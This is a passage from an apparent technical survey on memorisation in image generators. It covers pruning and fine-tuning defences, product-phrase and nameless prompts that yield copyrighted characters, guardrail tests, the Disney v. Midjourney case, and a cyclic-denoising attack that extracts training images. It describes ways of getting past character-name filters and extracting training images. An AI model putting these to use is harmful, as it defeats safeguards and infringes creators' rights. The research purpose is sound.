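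The defence did little against product phrases. Yarkoni and colleagues tried it on the 43 collocations that had produced templates in their main study. In this test, 28 of them produced templates without the defence and 22 did with it. The count fell from 43 to 28 even without the defence, so it depends on how the test is run, and part of the drop from 28 to 22 could be chance. A detector that misses more than a quarter of copies will also often fail to start the defence.

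Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also switch off a defence that adjusts the prompt. Some researchers have therefore tried to change the model itself by pruning, which means removing the weights or switching off the neurons that seem responsible for a copy. Most of the weight-altering methods that Di and colleagues tested removed over 90% of verbatim copies. Background copies also became much rarer, but foreground copies persisted.

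They then tried a stronger version of the neuron-removal method from *Finding NeMo*. They sorted the 500 prompts into 12 clusters by meaning, collected the neurons linked to any prompt in a cluster and switched them off together. This suits template groups better than treating each prompt separately, because it also covers related phrases. Their scale gives 2 points for turning a verbatim copy into a new picture. The average score rose from 0.74 to 0.83, but some verbatim copies remained.

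*Finding DoRI* shows why pruning is unreliable even when it appears to work. After pruning, the original captions produced few or no copies, but the researchers recovered most of the images by varying the encoded text that goes into the network. Pruning had broken the link between the captions and the images without removing the images from the model.

The same study found no small set of weights that held a memorised image. Many different text inputs could trigger the same image, and they produced different activity inside the network. Pruning methods choose weights by that activity, so they selected different weights for different inputs. With one method, removing ten times as many weights stopped the copies but badly damaged the model's other images.

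Fine-tuning the whole model worked better. The researchers trained it to respond to many different triggers with pictures that were similar in content but not copies, and mixed in ordinary training images to preserve its general quality. Afterwards, their search recovered only one of the exact copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image with many duplicates in the training data. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which makes only a small correction to the model, did not remove the memorised images, although it had been enough to teach a model the mug templates.

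*Finding DoRI* mainly tests exact copies. Pruning also left template copies that other inputs could bring back, but the researchers note that SSCD does not measure such copies properly because part of the picture varies. Their fine-tuning method requires a list of the memorised images, so developers would first have to find the templates, including those that appear only when someone asks for a pillow or a phone case.

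## Everyday prompts, newer models and commercial services

Template copies matter more if ordinary users' prompts can produce them, so Yarkoni and colleagues searched two public collections of real prompts for the product phrases they had taken from shop websites. They found thousands of matches, and some of these prompts produced template copies when the researchers ran them. Commercial services have also produced close copies of film frames, and recognisable film and game characters, from prompts that don't name a film or character. Hollywood studios now use such pictures as evidence in court.

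### Product phrases in real prompts

In a collection of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts, 12,706 contained one of the phrases, or about one in 560. In DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, 818 did, or one in 2,200. Counting each distinct prompt once, the totals are 3,883 for Midjourney and 660 for Stable Diffusion.

These counts show that people use the phrases, but not how often they received a copy. The researchers couldn't check the original pictures because the links to Midjourney's had expired and DiffusionDB had too many. Instead, they took the shortest prompts, 20 from Midjourney and 15 from DiffusionDB, generated new pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4, and looked for templates they already knew. Template copies appeared for 8 of the 20 Midjourney prompts and 7 of the 15 from DiffusionDB.

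One of the DiffusionDB prompts was "Walter White wall mural". Whoever wrote it probably just wanted a picture of Walter White, the main character of the television series *Breaking Bad*, on a wall. Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced a picture that copies elements of an existing web image. The phrase "Wall Mural" had already produced a template, so it probably caused the copying, rather than the character's name.

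The combined result, 15 of 35 or 43%, does not measure how often real prompts produce copies, because the researchers chose short prompts that consist mostly of the product phrase. In a longer prompt, the other words have more influence on the picture, and even a few may make a difference. The share for these user-written prompts was lower than the 65% of productive phrases that gave a template in the bright-ending test without the defence, although the two tests differ in other ways.

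Users are also less likely to see a template when they generate fewer pictures. The researchers usually generate 25 to 50 pictures per prompt, while Midjourney returns four at a time. If a template appears in one picture out of 50, a user who generates four has about an 8% chance of seeing it. The researchers ran the 8 successful Midjourney prompts on Stable Diffusion, so the results don't show what Midjourney's own users received. On the other hand, the researchers looked only for templates they had already identified, and could have missed others.

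A proper estimate would need a random sample of all prompts, run on the model that people used. In the logs, 0.18% of the Midjourney prompts and 0.05% of the Stable Diffusion prompts contained one of the known phrases. Those figures are a rough upper limit on the share of prompts that produced copies through those phrases.

### The same phrases on other models

Yarkoni and colleagues also tested five other models with the phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Two of them, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4, date from about the same time as v1.4. Webster had already found template copies in both using captions from the training data, but short product phrases were enough to produce them.

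DeepFloyd's pictures had such low contrast that the clique search was impractical, so the researchers looked for copies by eye. They recovered known templates and used Google Lens to find others that had not appeared in Stable Diffusion v1.4. A list of templates from one model therefore does not cover every template in another, even when the same phrases work on both.

Midjourney has no public programming interface, so Yarkoni and colleagues entered a limited set of prompts through the chat service Discord and collected the four pictures returned for each. Midjourney version 4 reproduced some of the templates from Stable Diffusion and blended others. Two unrelated models are unlikely to generate the same shop photograph by chance, so both most likely learned it from the web.

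The other three models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, date from 2024. All three produced some template copies, but Yarkoni and colleagues found less memorisation in them than in the older models. Midjourney v6.1 usually changed details of the copied scene. Given the prompt "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt", which had produced a nearly exact copy on an older model, it still produced a picture closely resembling the source.

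The evidence for all five models consists of examples. Yarkoni and colleagues do not report how many prompts they tried on each model or how many failed, so we cannot rank the models or calculate how much copying has declined. They also used phrases chosen because they had worked on v1.4. Other phrases might work on a newer model with different training data, and this test would miss them.

The researchers also report fainter traces of memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion 3.5. For example, older models had reproduced a photograph of a person with a round beach towel. Version 3.5 no longer copied the whole picture, but the person's pose was still recognisable. The prompt was a long Amazon product description, including the brand name, tassels and a diameter of 59 inches, into which the researchers inserted "Abstract Art", "Floral" or "Galaxy".

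This is much weaker evidence than a copy generated from the prompt "Beach Towel" alone. The description came from the listing for the source picture, so the researchers already knew which photograph they were looking for, and few users would type such a prompt. A pose can also recur by chance, especially in advertisements for the same kind of product. The example makes it plausible that version 3.5 learned something from the photograph, but an attacker who did not already have the template would probably not have noticed the resemblance.

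### Film stills from Midjourney and DALL-E 3

An attacker can obtain film stills without knowing anything about shops or web crawls. Late in 2023, the film artist Reid Southen began asking an early release of Midjourney v6 for scenes from well-known films, and some of the results were nearly identical to actual shots. The Decoder describes one example in which the prompt "Joaquin Phoenix Joker movie, 2019, screens from movie, movie scene" returned an almost exact match for a scene from *Joker*, with differences mainly in lighting and colour.

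That prompt names the film and the actor, so the result would hardly surprise a user. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then removed the names. In examples from beSpacific's *We Asked A.I. to Create the Joker. It Generated a Copyrighted Image*, which reproduces part of a New York Times report, "videogame hedgehog" produced Sega's Sonic, "animated toys" produced Woody and Buzz from *Toy Story*, and "popular movie screencap" produced Iron Man.

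In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2024), Marcus and Southen gave Midjourney a prompt containing only the word "screencap" and routine settings. It returned images that closely resembled frames from particular films. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, also produced familiar characters from prompts that did not name them, and the prompt "animated toys" produced a whole group of them.

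Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks. They do not say how many prompts failed, so their results show that such copies occur but not how often. Other people soon got similar results. Marcus writes in *The potential GenAI copyright infringement* that a journalist at Tom's Hardware reproduced the main findings.

The film frames and the characters are different kinds of evidence. A picture with the same pose, camera angle and background as a particular frame is close to the verbatim copies that Carlini and colleagues extracted. A picture of Sonic in a new pose is more like the recognisable picture of Barack Obama that they excluded. The model must have learned what Sonic looks like, but it may not have copied any one picture of him.

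Bohacek and Farid (2025), in *GenAI Confessions*, provide some further evidence that the film stills were in Midjourney's training data. They took 10 pictures that Midjourney v6 appeared to have memorised and used each, with its caption, as the starting point for new pictures. They tried four settings for how closely Midjourney should follow the starting picture, generated 10 pictures at each, and measured how much the closest one differed from the original. The suspected training pictures changed less than 10 comparison pictures with similar content.

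The same method had distinguished 74 memorised pictures from comparison pictures with 93% accuracy on Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose training data are public. The Midjourney result is less conclusive because the sample is small and Bohacek and Farid chose pictures that already seemed memorised. They also made the comparison pictures with another image generator, which could account for part of the difference.

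Midjourney responded by banning Southen. It also closed the further accounts he opened to finish the tests, without refunding his subscriptions. Shortly before Christmas 2023, Midjourney added wording to its terms of service that threatened users with a ban or legal action if they tried to infringe intellectual property. Marcus and Southen objected that such terms could discourage outsiders from testing the service.

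In November 2023, OpenAI offered to protect users against copyright claims, with some restrictions. It also seems to have blocked individual prompts as people reported them. One prompt that had produced the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO later returned a refusal.

### Characters without their names

Marcus and Southen picked their prompts by trial and error. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same effect systematically with 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. The study used the language model GPT-4V to decide whether each generated picture showed a copyrighted character. On 200 test pictures, GPT-4V agreed with the majority of six human judges 82.5% of the time.

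On Playground v2.5, an open model, prompts with the characters' names produced about 30 of the 50 characters. Descriptions of about 60 words, without the names, produced about 24. When He and colleagues replaced three letters in each name at random, only one character appeared.

The researchers also looked for shorter prompts. They used GPT-4 to generate 50 keywords for each character and ranked the keywords by how often they appeared with the character's name in LAION captions. The top five keywords worked almost as well as a 60-word description, and the top 20 worked better. Rankings based on ordinary text were mostly less effective, which suggests that the link between a word and a character comes partly from image captions. For example, the two keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario.

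A 60-word description of Mario effectively requests him without using his name, so it shows more about avoiding a filter than about accidental copying. The prompt "videogame, plumber" is better evidence of accidental copying, because a user might want a new character who is a plumber. But He and colleagues chose their keywords with particular characters in mind, so their success rates do not apply to ordinary prompts either.

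DALL-E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman, but descriptions of such characters could still get through. DALL-E 3 also rewrites prompts before generating a picture. Luxi He and colleagues imitated this step on Playground v2.5, using instructions that people had extracted from OpenAI's system. Rewriting reduced the number of copyrighted characters the model generated from about 30 to 14. It often failed because it removed the name but kept the description, so a rewritten prompt for Mario still asked for a man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

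Adding a negative prompt, a list of things the picture should not contain, worked much better. It replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so each denoising step moves the picture away from the listed things. With rewritten prompts and a negative prompt containing the character's name and typical keywords, Playground produced only about 4 of the 50 characters. The pictures still matched the general request, such as a cartoon mouse in place of Mickey Mouse. A service can use this defence only if it first works out which character a prompt might produce, and He and colleagues assumed that it could.

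### Commercial models in 2026

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, Sony AI, March 2026) reports a larger test of 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1, Google's Nano Banana and Imagen 4, and the open model FLUX.1-dev. The 1,809 prompts covered 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts gave the name, while others contained only keywords or a description written by a language model.

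When the prompt did not contain the name, the models refused 7–8% of requests on average and produced something recognisable for 27–28%. Across all prompts, Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half, while Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1%. The three open models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, refused none.

Filters were much better at catching names. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name, and most of the requests they accepted were for logos. Logos were the easiest to obtain overall. Of 56 prompts for the Apple logo, 34 produced it, and the models refused only 4.

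The exact percentages are uncertain because Hoag and colleagues relied on an automatic detector that was only 68% accurate. Judging by its published scores, it flagged about 86% of the pictures it should have, but also nearly half of those it should not have. The second figure may be too high because the detector looked for any character or logo, while the human labels recorded only whether a picture contained the intended one. Some apparent false alarms may therefore have been pictures of a different character or logo. Even so, the true share of recognisable pictures could be well below 27%.

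The detector identified recognisable subjects, not copies of particular images. The results show that filters in March 2026 still let through many descriptions of famous characters. The results do not show whether the same models reproduce film frames or shop templates, which Hoag and colleagues did not set out to test.

### Generated pictures in court

Courts have begun to deal with such images. He et al. mention a 2024 case in which a Chinese court held an image service liable for generating Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The main American case on film characters began on 11 June 2025, when Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California (*Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement*, 2025).

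The studios call Midjourney "a virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. Some prompts in their complaint ask for Darth Vader or the Minions by name. According to Georgetown Law, others name no character. These include "animated toys" and "popular movie screencap", which Marcus and Southen had used, and a request for black armour with a "light sword", which produced Darth Vader. The studios argue that Midjourney could reject such requests or screen the finished pictures, as other services do. They say it already blocks violence and nudity, and that it ignored their demands to stop.

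According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney denies regurgitating its training material and says it uses patterns and techniques learned from it, as an artist would. This defence is hard to reconcile with an output that nearly matches a film frame. It fits a new picture of Darth Vader better, but may not help Midjourney even then, since copyright can protect a character's distinctive features as well as individual pictures. The studios therefore don't have to meet the strict tests for memorisation that researchers use.

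Prompts without character names also affect the question of who is responsible. The studios' main claim is that Midjourney itself infringes. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they also argue that if the court decides subscribers are the ones who infringe, Midjourney is still liable for helping them. Someone who types "animated toys" has not asked for Woody or Buzz, which makes it harder to blame the user.

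The claim about helping users became harder to win in March 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in a case between the internet provider Cox and several record companies. Baker Botts' *A Crack In The Door That Cox Communications Slammed Shut* (2026) explains that knowing about users' infringement is no longer enough to make a provider liable. A provider is liable only if it actively encouraged the infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. In July, Midjourney asked the court to dismiss the claim on this basis (Lidgett, *Midjourney Seeks To Narrow Disney AI Copyright Claims*, 2026). The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Moreno, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, 2026).

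The lawsuit may also provide the verification that outside researchers lack. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over the data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the data includes the captions and any stored image vectors, and that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios' experts will be able to search the data for the source of a generated frame and count that source's duplicates. The data will go to the studios' lawyers and experts, so other researchers will learn only what becomes public through the case.

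As of early December 2026, the court has not decided whether Midjourney's pictures infringe copyright. The case now includes a similar lawsuit that Warner Bros. filed in September 2025. At a hearing on 23 November, the judge was inclined to let the studios pursue their claim that Midjourney encouraged users to infringe, according to Clough's *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (2026). The judge doubted that the court could settle a dispute about Midjourney's public image gallery from the written claims alone. The two sides had until 19 August to try private mediation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025), but the case was still active three months later. Both sides proposed timetables that run well into 2027 and include a trial of about 14 court days, according to Graphic Policy's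 *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025).

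## Repeated noising and denoising without a prompt

Cyclic denoising uses no text prompt, unlike attacks that steer an image generator with captions, product names or descriptions of film characters. The attacker adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it, and feeds the result back in, thousands of times. Sharma and Martiniani introduced the attack in June 2026. They found that Stable Diffusion v1.4 keeps returning to certain pictures, which they call attractors. These include shop photographs, company logos and the placeholders that websites show when an image is missing.

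### How a cycle works

A run can start from a photograph, a picture the model generated earlier, or pure noise. In Stable Diffusion, the program works on the compressed latent. Each cycle first mixes fresh noise into the current latent zₙ, as in training, up to step t = γT. Here T is the last step of the noise schedule, and γ, the cycling amplitude, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise each cycle adds. The sampler then removes all the noise, from step t down to zero, and the result becomes zₙ₊₁. If a full picture takes 50 denoising steps, a cycle at γ = 0.5 takes 25.

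For their main experiments, Sharma and Martiniani gave Stable Diffusion an empty prompt and switched off guidance. They didn't inspect or change the model's weights. Their sampler adds a little random noise during denoising, so two runs from the same latent take different paths.

To see whether a run has settled, the program measures the cosine of the angle between each latent and the one before it:

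cos(zₙ, zₙ₋₁) = zₙ · zₙ₋₁ / (‖zₙ‖ ‖zₙ₋₁‖)

If this value stays close to 1 for hundreds of cycles, the attacker decodes the latent and looks at the picture. The paper sets no numerical cut-off for such a plateau, so the attacker chooses candidates partly by judgement.

*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) had described a similar procedure called re-denoising. Models trained on small datasets returned to the same training images after a disturbance, while models trained on large ones did not. Stable Diffusion's training set is very large, but some pictures occur in it hundreds of times, which could make the model behave more like one trained on a small dataset when it generates those pictures.

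Sharma and Martiniani took the idea of cycling from the physics of disordered solids. When such a solid is sheared back and forth slightly, its particles soon return to the same positions after every cycle. Stronger shearing moves the particles out of weak arrangements and lets them reach more stable ones, but above a certain strength they never settle. The comparison helps explain why the amount of noise matters, but we can't use it to determine whether a stable picture came from the training set.

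### What the amount of noise changes

Sharma and Martiniani ran 10 starting latents of each kind for 10,000 cycles at a range of amplitudes. The table describes some of these runs. Its second column, calculated from Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, gives √ᾱₜ, the share of the latent's strength that remains after the noising step.

| γ | Strength remaining | What the run produced |
|---|---|---|
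| 0.1 | 95% | Stripes that travel across the frame |
| 0.2 | 87% | A nearly single-coloured picture |
| 0.7 | 29% | One bag, until the end of the run |
| 0.74 | 25% | Mixed scenes and portraits, then changing sofas, then catalogue-style products |
| 0.84 | 16% | A room with a white sofa, for part of the run |
| 1.0 | 7% | A new picture in almost every cycle |

At amplitudes up to 0.4, the noise is too weak to rearrange a picture. The model keeps reworking small details until only a blank field, a saturated pattern or a simple shape remains. Moving stripes are much rarer than blank fields. Sharma and Martiniani compare the stripes to the patterns that appear when someone repeatedly blurs and sharpens a photograph. These runs yielded no training images.

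Moderate amplitudes produced logos and placeholders, including the logo of the furniture shop Sweetpea and Willow, a camera icon, and the picture that the photo-hosting service PhotoShelter shows when a photograph is unavailable. These matter little for privacy, but they suggest that the attack finds pictures with identical copies across the web. At higher amplitudes, runs usually left the logos quickly and settled on more detailed pictures, such as backpacks and a golf bag by Ogio, a tote bag, and furnished rooms.

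As γ rises past a critical value, the average similarity between successive results drops sharply. The curves for the three kinds of starting latent nearly coincide, so the critical value seems to depend on the model rather than on the starting latent. Runs from different starting points and at nearby amplitudes also recovered the same pictures. Sharma and Martiniani suggest using the set of recovered pictures as a fingerprint of the model. This would work only if different models gave different sets, and they tried only one text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion v1.4.

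Close to γ = 1, the results are almost independent of each other. Stable Diffusion's schedule never reaches pure noise, so 7% of the image's signal strength remains. Memorised images can still appear at this amplitude, but they no longer form a plateau that could be used to identify them.

Noise schedules differ between models, so an attacker has to find the useful range of γ again for each one. At γ = 0.39, a Stable Diffusion latent keeps about 66% of its strength, while an image in the small CIFAR-10 model that Sharma and Martiniani also tested keeps about 46%.

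### Two rooms in 10,000 cycles

The longest example in the paper is a run at γ = 0.86 that began with a photograph from ImageNet. At this amplitude, the noise leaves about 15% of the latent's strength. The picture changed with every cycle at first, then settled on the room with the yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles. After a brief period of change, it settled on a second room, with a white couch and paintings on a grey wall, for about as many cycles. It then changed again for a longer period before returning to the second room, where the run ended.

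The layout of both rooms came back after every cycle, while the artworks on the walls kept changing. Both scenes are template copies, like those that product phrases produce. Sharma and Martiniani list their source as a page on the art-printing site Fine Art America that sells a poster of John F. Kennedy. They note that the captions of such pictures describe the artwork and not the room.

A fixed layout with changing details is unusual at so much noise. In *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly noised and denoised 20 ImageNet photographs with another diffusion model. With little noise, a picture's general content lasted longer than its details, but at γ = 0.8 it faded slightly faster. The comparison is rough because the two models have different noise schedules, but it is consistent with the rooms being specific to Stable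 Diffusion.

The rooms are also the best-verified finds, because Somepalli and colleagues had already traced both scenes to duplicates in LAION. They used captions from the training set, while cyclic denoising recovered the same scenes without captions.

Sharma and Martiniani did not run their attack on version 2.1, which barely copies from the same groups of duplicates when prompted with their captions. If repeated noising and denoising in version 2.1 still stayed on the pictures of rooms, the model would have retained training images that it no longer reproduces from prompts.

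### Cars from CIFAR-10

Stable Diffusion's attractors could come from how it compresses pictures. To rule this out, Sharma and Martiniani repeated the experiment on a public pixel-space model trained on CIFAR-10. They used 50 starting pictures at each amplitude and 250 denoising steps for a full pass.

One run at γ = 0.39 settled on an image of a car, left it briefly, settled on its mirror image, and later escaped again. The researchers think the pair arose because training programs often flip pictures horizontally. The car matches a training image that the 2023 extraction study had already recovered from other CIFAR-10 models, and several other attractors also match images from that study.

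All of these runs started from CIFAR-10 training images, which fits poorly with the claim that the attack needs no training data. This would be a serious problem if runs simply stayed where they began. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, using models they had trained themselves. They started runs from training images, so every starting picture counted as a copy. The share of copies fell sharply over repeated cycles, and to almost zero in models that had not yet memorised anything. Starting from a training image is therefore not enough to keep a run there. Still, runs from pure noise would have better tested what an outsider could recover.

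### Why a run stays at one picture

Verma and colleagues worked out how strongly an ideal denoiser, one that has memorised its whole training set, would hold a run. It is convenient to divide the noisy picture by √ᾱₜ, so that the noise has variance q = (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance between training images xᵢ and xⱼ. If a cycle starts at xᵢ, it ends at xᵢ with a probability of at least

1 − ½ Σ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 8q), with the sum over all j ≠ i

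The chance of staying for M cycles in a row is at least this number to the power M. A run stays longer when there is less noise and the other training images are further away.

This hold can be very strong in Stable Diffusion, whose latents have 16,384 numbers each. If we treat those numbers as independent with variance 1, the squared distance between two unrelated latents is about 32,800. At γ = 0.86, q is about 46 and each rival image adds only about exp(−89) to the sum, so even a billion rivals would add a negligible amount. An ideal memoriser would therefore hold almost every training picture that had no close relatives in the data, even at an amplitude that seems to destroy the picture. Stable Diffusion evidently holds only some of them, so a long stay is evidence about what this particular network learned. At γ = 1, q is about 214 and each rival adds about exp(−19), so with several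 hundred million rivals the formula no longer guarantees that even an ideal memoriser would hold the picture.

The same formula suggests why the artworks change. Two shop pictures of the same room with different posters are much closer together than two unrelated pictures, so a run can move between them while the room stays the same.

*From Modes to Memories* measures the hold on a single picture more directly. It leaves out the random noise, fixes the noise level σ, and repeatedly applies the network's estimate of the clean picture:

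xₖ₊₁ = D_σ(xₖ)

The critical scale is the largest σ at which the result stays near the picture it started from. In a model trained on CIFAR-10 with some images deliberately repeated, the median critical scale was 0.14 for images that occurred once and between 1.04 and 1.43 for those with at least eight copies. Increasing the number of copies from eight to 800 multiplied it by only 1.38. This agrees with the theory, in which the critical scale grows in proportion to a picture's distance from its neighbours but only very slowly with the number of copies.

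A model can therefore memorise an image without duplicates if it is far enough from the rest of the training set. The researchers added coloured handwritten digits, which look nothing like the rest of CIFAR-10, to a training set of 10,000 images. Some of these digits never appeared among 100,000 generated pictures, yet the critical scale flagged 88% of them as memorised, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A model can thus hold a picture that it almost never generates. But this test starts from the picture, and an attacker who doesn't have it needs a run that comes close to it from a different starting point.

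### Does cycling find more than ordinary sampling?

Kang and colleagues proved a result that at first seems to leave cyclic denoising no advantage. Write P(x) for the probability of a picture x and U(x′, x) for the probability that one cycle turns x into x′. If the denoiser is exact, then

U(x′, x) · P(x) = U(x, x′) · P(x′)

Under this condition, cycling leaves the overall distribution unchanged. If 1 in 1,000 generated pictures is a copy, 1 in 1,000 will still be a copy after any number of cycles. A single run may stay at a copy for a long time, but other runs will rarely reach one.

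Trained networks behave differently. Verma and colleagues trained a model on 4,096 small CelebA faces. After 20,000 training steps, about 0.13% of the pictures it generated were copies by the test Bonnaire and colleagues used. They then repeatedly noised and denoised new pictures from this version of the model at γ = 0.1, and after 500 cycles more than 30% of the runs were at a copy. Earlier in training, when the generated samples contained no copies, 9.8% of runs were at a copy after 500 cycles at γ = 0.05.

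The most likely reason is that small errors in the network's denoising add up over many cycles and push runs towards the pictures it has learned most strongly. The researchers used one sampler to generate pictures and another to noise and denoise them, which may account for part of the change. Accumulated errors would also explain the blank pictures at low amplitudes, since an exact denoiser would not turn photographs into single-coloured fields. Kang and colleagues saw a similar decline in a language model, whose text eventually became nonsense as it repeatedly masked and refilled words.

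The increase from 0.13% to 30% looks much smaller after accounting for computation. At γ = 0.1, each cycle takes about 100 network evaluations, so 500 cycles take 50,000. Verma and colleagues used 500 evaluations for an ordinary picture, so they could have generated 100 ordinary pictures with the same computation. At a rate of 0.13%, 100 pictures have about a 12% chance of including a copy, so cycling was two to three times as likely to produce one. If ordinary pictures took only 50 evaluations each and contained copies at the same rate, ordinary sampling would be more likely to produce a copy than cycling. The percentages are also shares of runs, and many runs may have reached the same few training images.

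A similar comparison is missing for Stable Diffusion. Sharma and Martiniani argue that ordinary sampling may greatly underestimate what a model has memorised, but they don't report how often the two rooms appear when it generates pictures from an empty prompt. Some memorised pictures may not be very rare, since they can still recur near γ = 1, where cycling is almost the same as ordinary sampling.

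### Stable pictures that match no training image

A plateau makes a picture worth checking, but it doesn't prove that the picture comes from the training set. Verma and colleagues found many stable pictures, which they call degenerate attractors, that matched no single training image. Early in one model's training on 8,192 CIFAR-10 images, 51% of runs at γ = 0.05 ended at such a picture. The share fell to 16% later in training and to 1% after 200,000 steps.

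Most of the early false positives were stripes, blocks of colour or nearly uniform fields, which a person can dismiss at a glance. Some of the later ones contained recognisable objects and could pass for training images. Adding more noise removed many false positives. Early in training, raising the noise level γ from 0.05 to 0.1 cut their share from 51% to 2.5%, and at 0.2 there were none.

Given these figures, an attacker who found a convincing picture but no source for it could not safely call it a training image. The figures don't give the rate of false leads for Stable Diffusion, because it is far larger and its high-amplitude attractors are detailed photographs with close matches on the web.

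### Removing the prompt

Cyclic denoising also works with a prompt, so it can be tested on pictures the model is known to have memorised. Sharma and Martiniani ran Stable Diffusion v1.4 at γ = 0.78 with five prompts that trigger copies and one they had guessed, "Abbey Road album cover". They used five random starting points for each prompt. Once a run had settled, they removed the prompt, continued for 1,000 cycles, and compared each result with the picture at the moment of removal.

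| Prompt | Known to trigger a copy | Runs still at the picture after 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Ann Graham Lotz | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Prince and Warner Brothers (headline) | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Aretha Franklin lawsuit (headline) | Yes | 1 of 5 |
| Freddy Adu signing (headline) | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| Netflix subscribers (headline) | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| Abbey Road album cover | No | 0 of 5 |

With the prompt in place, the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz appeared in all five runs and stayed. The researchers then removed her name, and in four of the runs the portrait was still there 1,000 cycles later, when they stopped the test.

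The Abbey Road prompt gave a rough picture of people on a zebra crossing, never the actual album cover. The picture varied slightly from cycle to cycle, and all five runs lost it within a few cycles of the prompt's removal. The prompt "Mona Lisa" also gave a recognisable but changing picture that wasn't a copy. In these cases the prompt kept the general subject the same, and the model had no fixed picture to return to.

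Sharma and Martiniani conclude that pictures which last longer without their prompt are more strongly memorised. Lasting a long time is good evidence of memorisation, but disappearing early is only weak evidence against it, because 16 of the 25 runs with known copies had left the picture by the end, including all 10 for Freddy Adu and Netflix. These runs differed from those for Abbey Road only in how quickly they left the picture, and one guessed prompt is too small a control group to set a dividing line.

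Once a run reaches Ann Graham Lotz's portrait, the model keeps reproducing it, but the paper reports no prompt-free run that found it. The prompt-free finds for which the paper lists sources are rooms, bags, logos and placeholders, whereas 58% of the images extracted by the 2023 caption-based attack showed a recognisable person. Prompt-free runs may reach shop pictures much more easily than portraits, although the paper shows only a selection of what they found.

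Prompts can also help a run reach a copy that the first picture doesn't resemble. Verma and colleagues tested trigger prompts from *MemBench* on Stable Diffusion v1.4. With the prompt "insights with laura unknown", the first picture had an SSCD score of only 0.20 with the training image. Cycling at γ = 0.1 never reached that image, but a run at γ = 0.9 from the same first picture settled on it after 35 cycles, and another run took 70.

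Cycling takes a lot of computation to test whether a known prompt triggers copies. Verma and colleagues compared it with the detector by Wen and colleagues on 500 memorised prompts and 2,000 others. At a 1% false-alarm rate, cycling identified 87% of the memorised prompts after 60 cycles, while the older detector identified 84% without cycling, a difference within the margin of error.

### What the attack costs

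At γ = 0.7 with 50 steps for a full pass, each cycle takes 35 network evaluations. Ten starting points and 10,000 cycles therefore need

10 × 10,000 × 35 = 3.5 million evaluations

That would be enough to generate 70,000 ordinary images at 50 network evaluations each, or 35,000 with guidance, which runs the network twice per step. Sharma and Martiniani processed the ten runs together in about eight hours on one L40S, a data-centre graphics card. The whole study took less than 1,000 hours on such cards, including the CIFAR-10 runs and the runs at low amplitudes that produced only blank pictures and stripes.

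The 2023 attack, which generated 175 million images, needed about 2.8 billion evaluations, 800 times as many as these ten runs. Webster's scoring of captions needed 2.1 million. The attack with product phrases needed at most 570,000 and found 67 templates. The single run that found the two rooms took 430,000, so cyclic denoising is not obviously the most efficient way to find shop templates. An attacker could reduce the number of evaluations by stopping or restarting a run as soon as a plateau appears.

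Repeated noising and denoising most clearly reduces the work of examining the output. Ten runs give ten similarity curves, and a person has to look only at the plateaus, whereas 70,000 separate images would need an automatic search for repeated pictures. The attacker also doesn't need a list of captions, an archive of shop pages or an additional trained network, unlike with SIDE, which steers an unprompted model using labels made from the model's own output.

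### What remains uncounted

Sharma and Martiniani do not say how many different training images they recovered. Their list of web sources has 11 entries, one of which covers both rooms, and they describe the pictures in the paper as a selection. Without a total, it is impossible to calculate a cost per image or compare the attack's yield with the counts in earlier studies.

They also don't know what share of the memorised images a set of runs finds. Many runs ended at the same few attractors, especially the two rooms, so additional runs may mostly return to those. Webster's 153 copied images from Stable Diffusion v1 could serve as a benchmark. If cycling recovered only a few of them, an auditor who found nothing new in a set of runs could not conclude that few memorised images remained.

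Most of the matches on Stable Diffusion rest on reverse image search, which can't confirm that a picture was in LAION. The researchers visited the web pages in May 2026, about five years after the crawl behind LAION-5B ended. Only the two rooms have a confirmed source in the dataset. The dataset's records are public, so others could search them for the remaining pictures.

The attack requires access to the sampler. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer has this, but a service that only accepts a prompt and returns a finished picture doesn't provide it. Some services let users upload a picture and choose how much to change it, which is close to a single cycle of noising and denoising, but Sharma and Martiniani did not try the attack on any of them.

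## Sampling guided towards training images

A guided attack changes the denoising steps so that samples reach training images more often, whereas in cyclic denoising the attacker waits for the output to settle on a memorised picture. Researchers have steered samples with three signals: clusters in the model's own output, a membership-inference score, and the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

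### Classifier guidance

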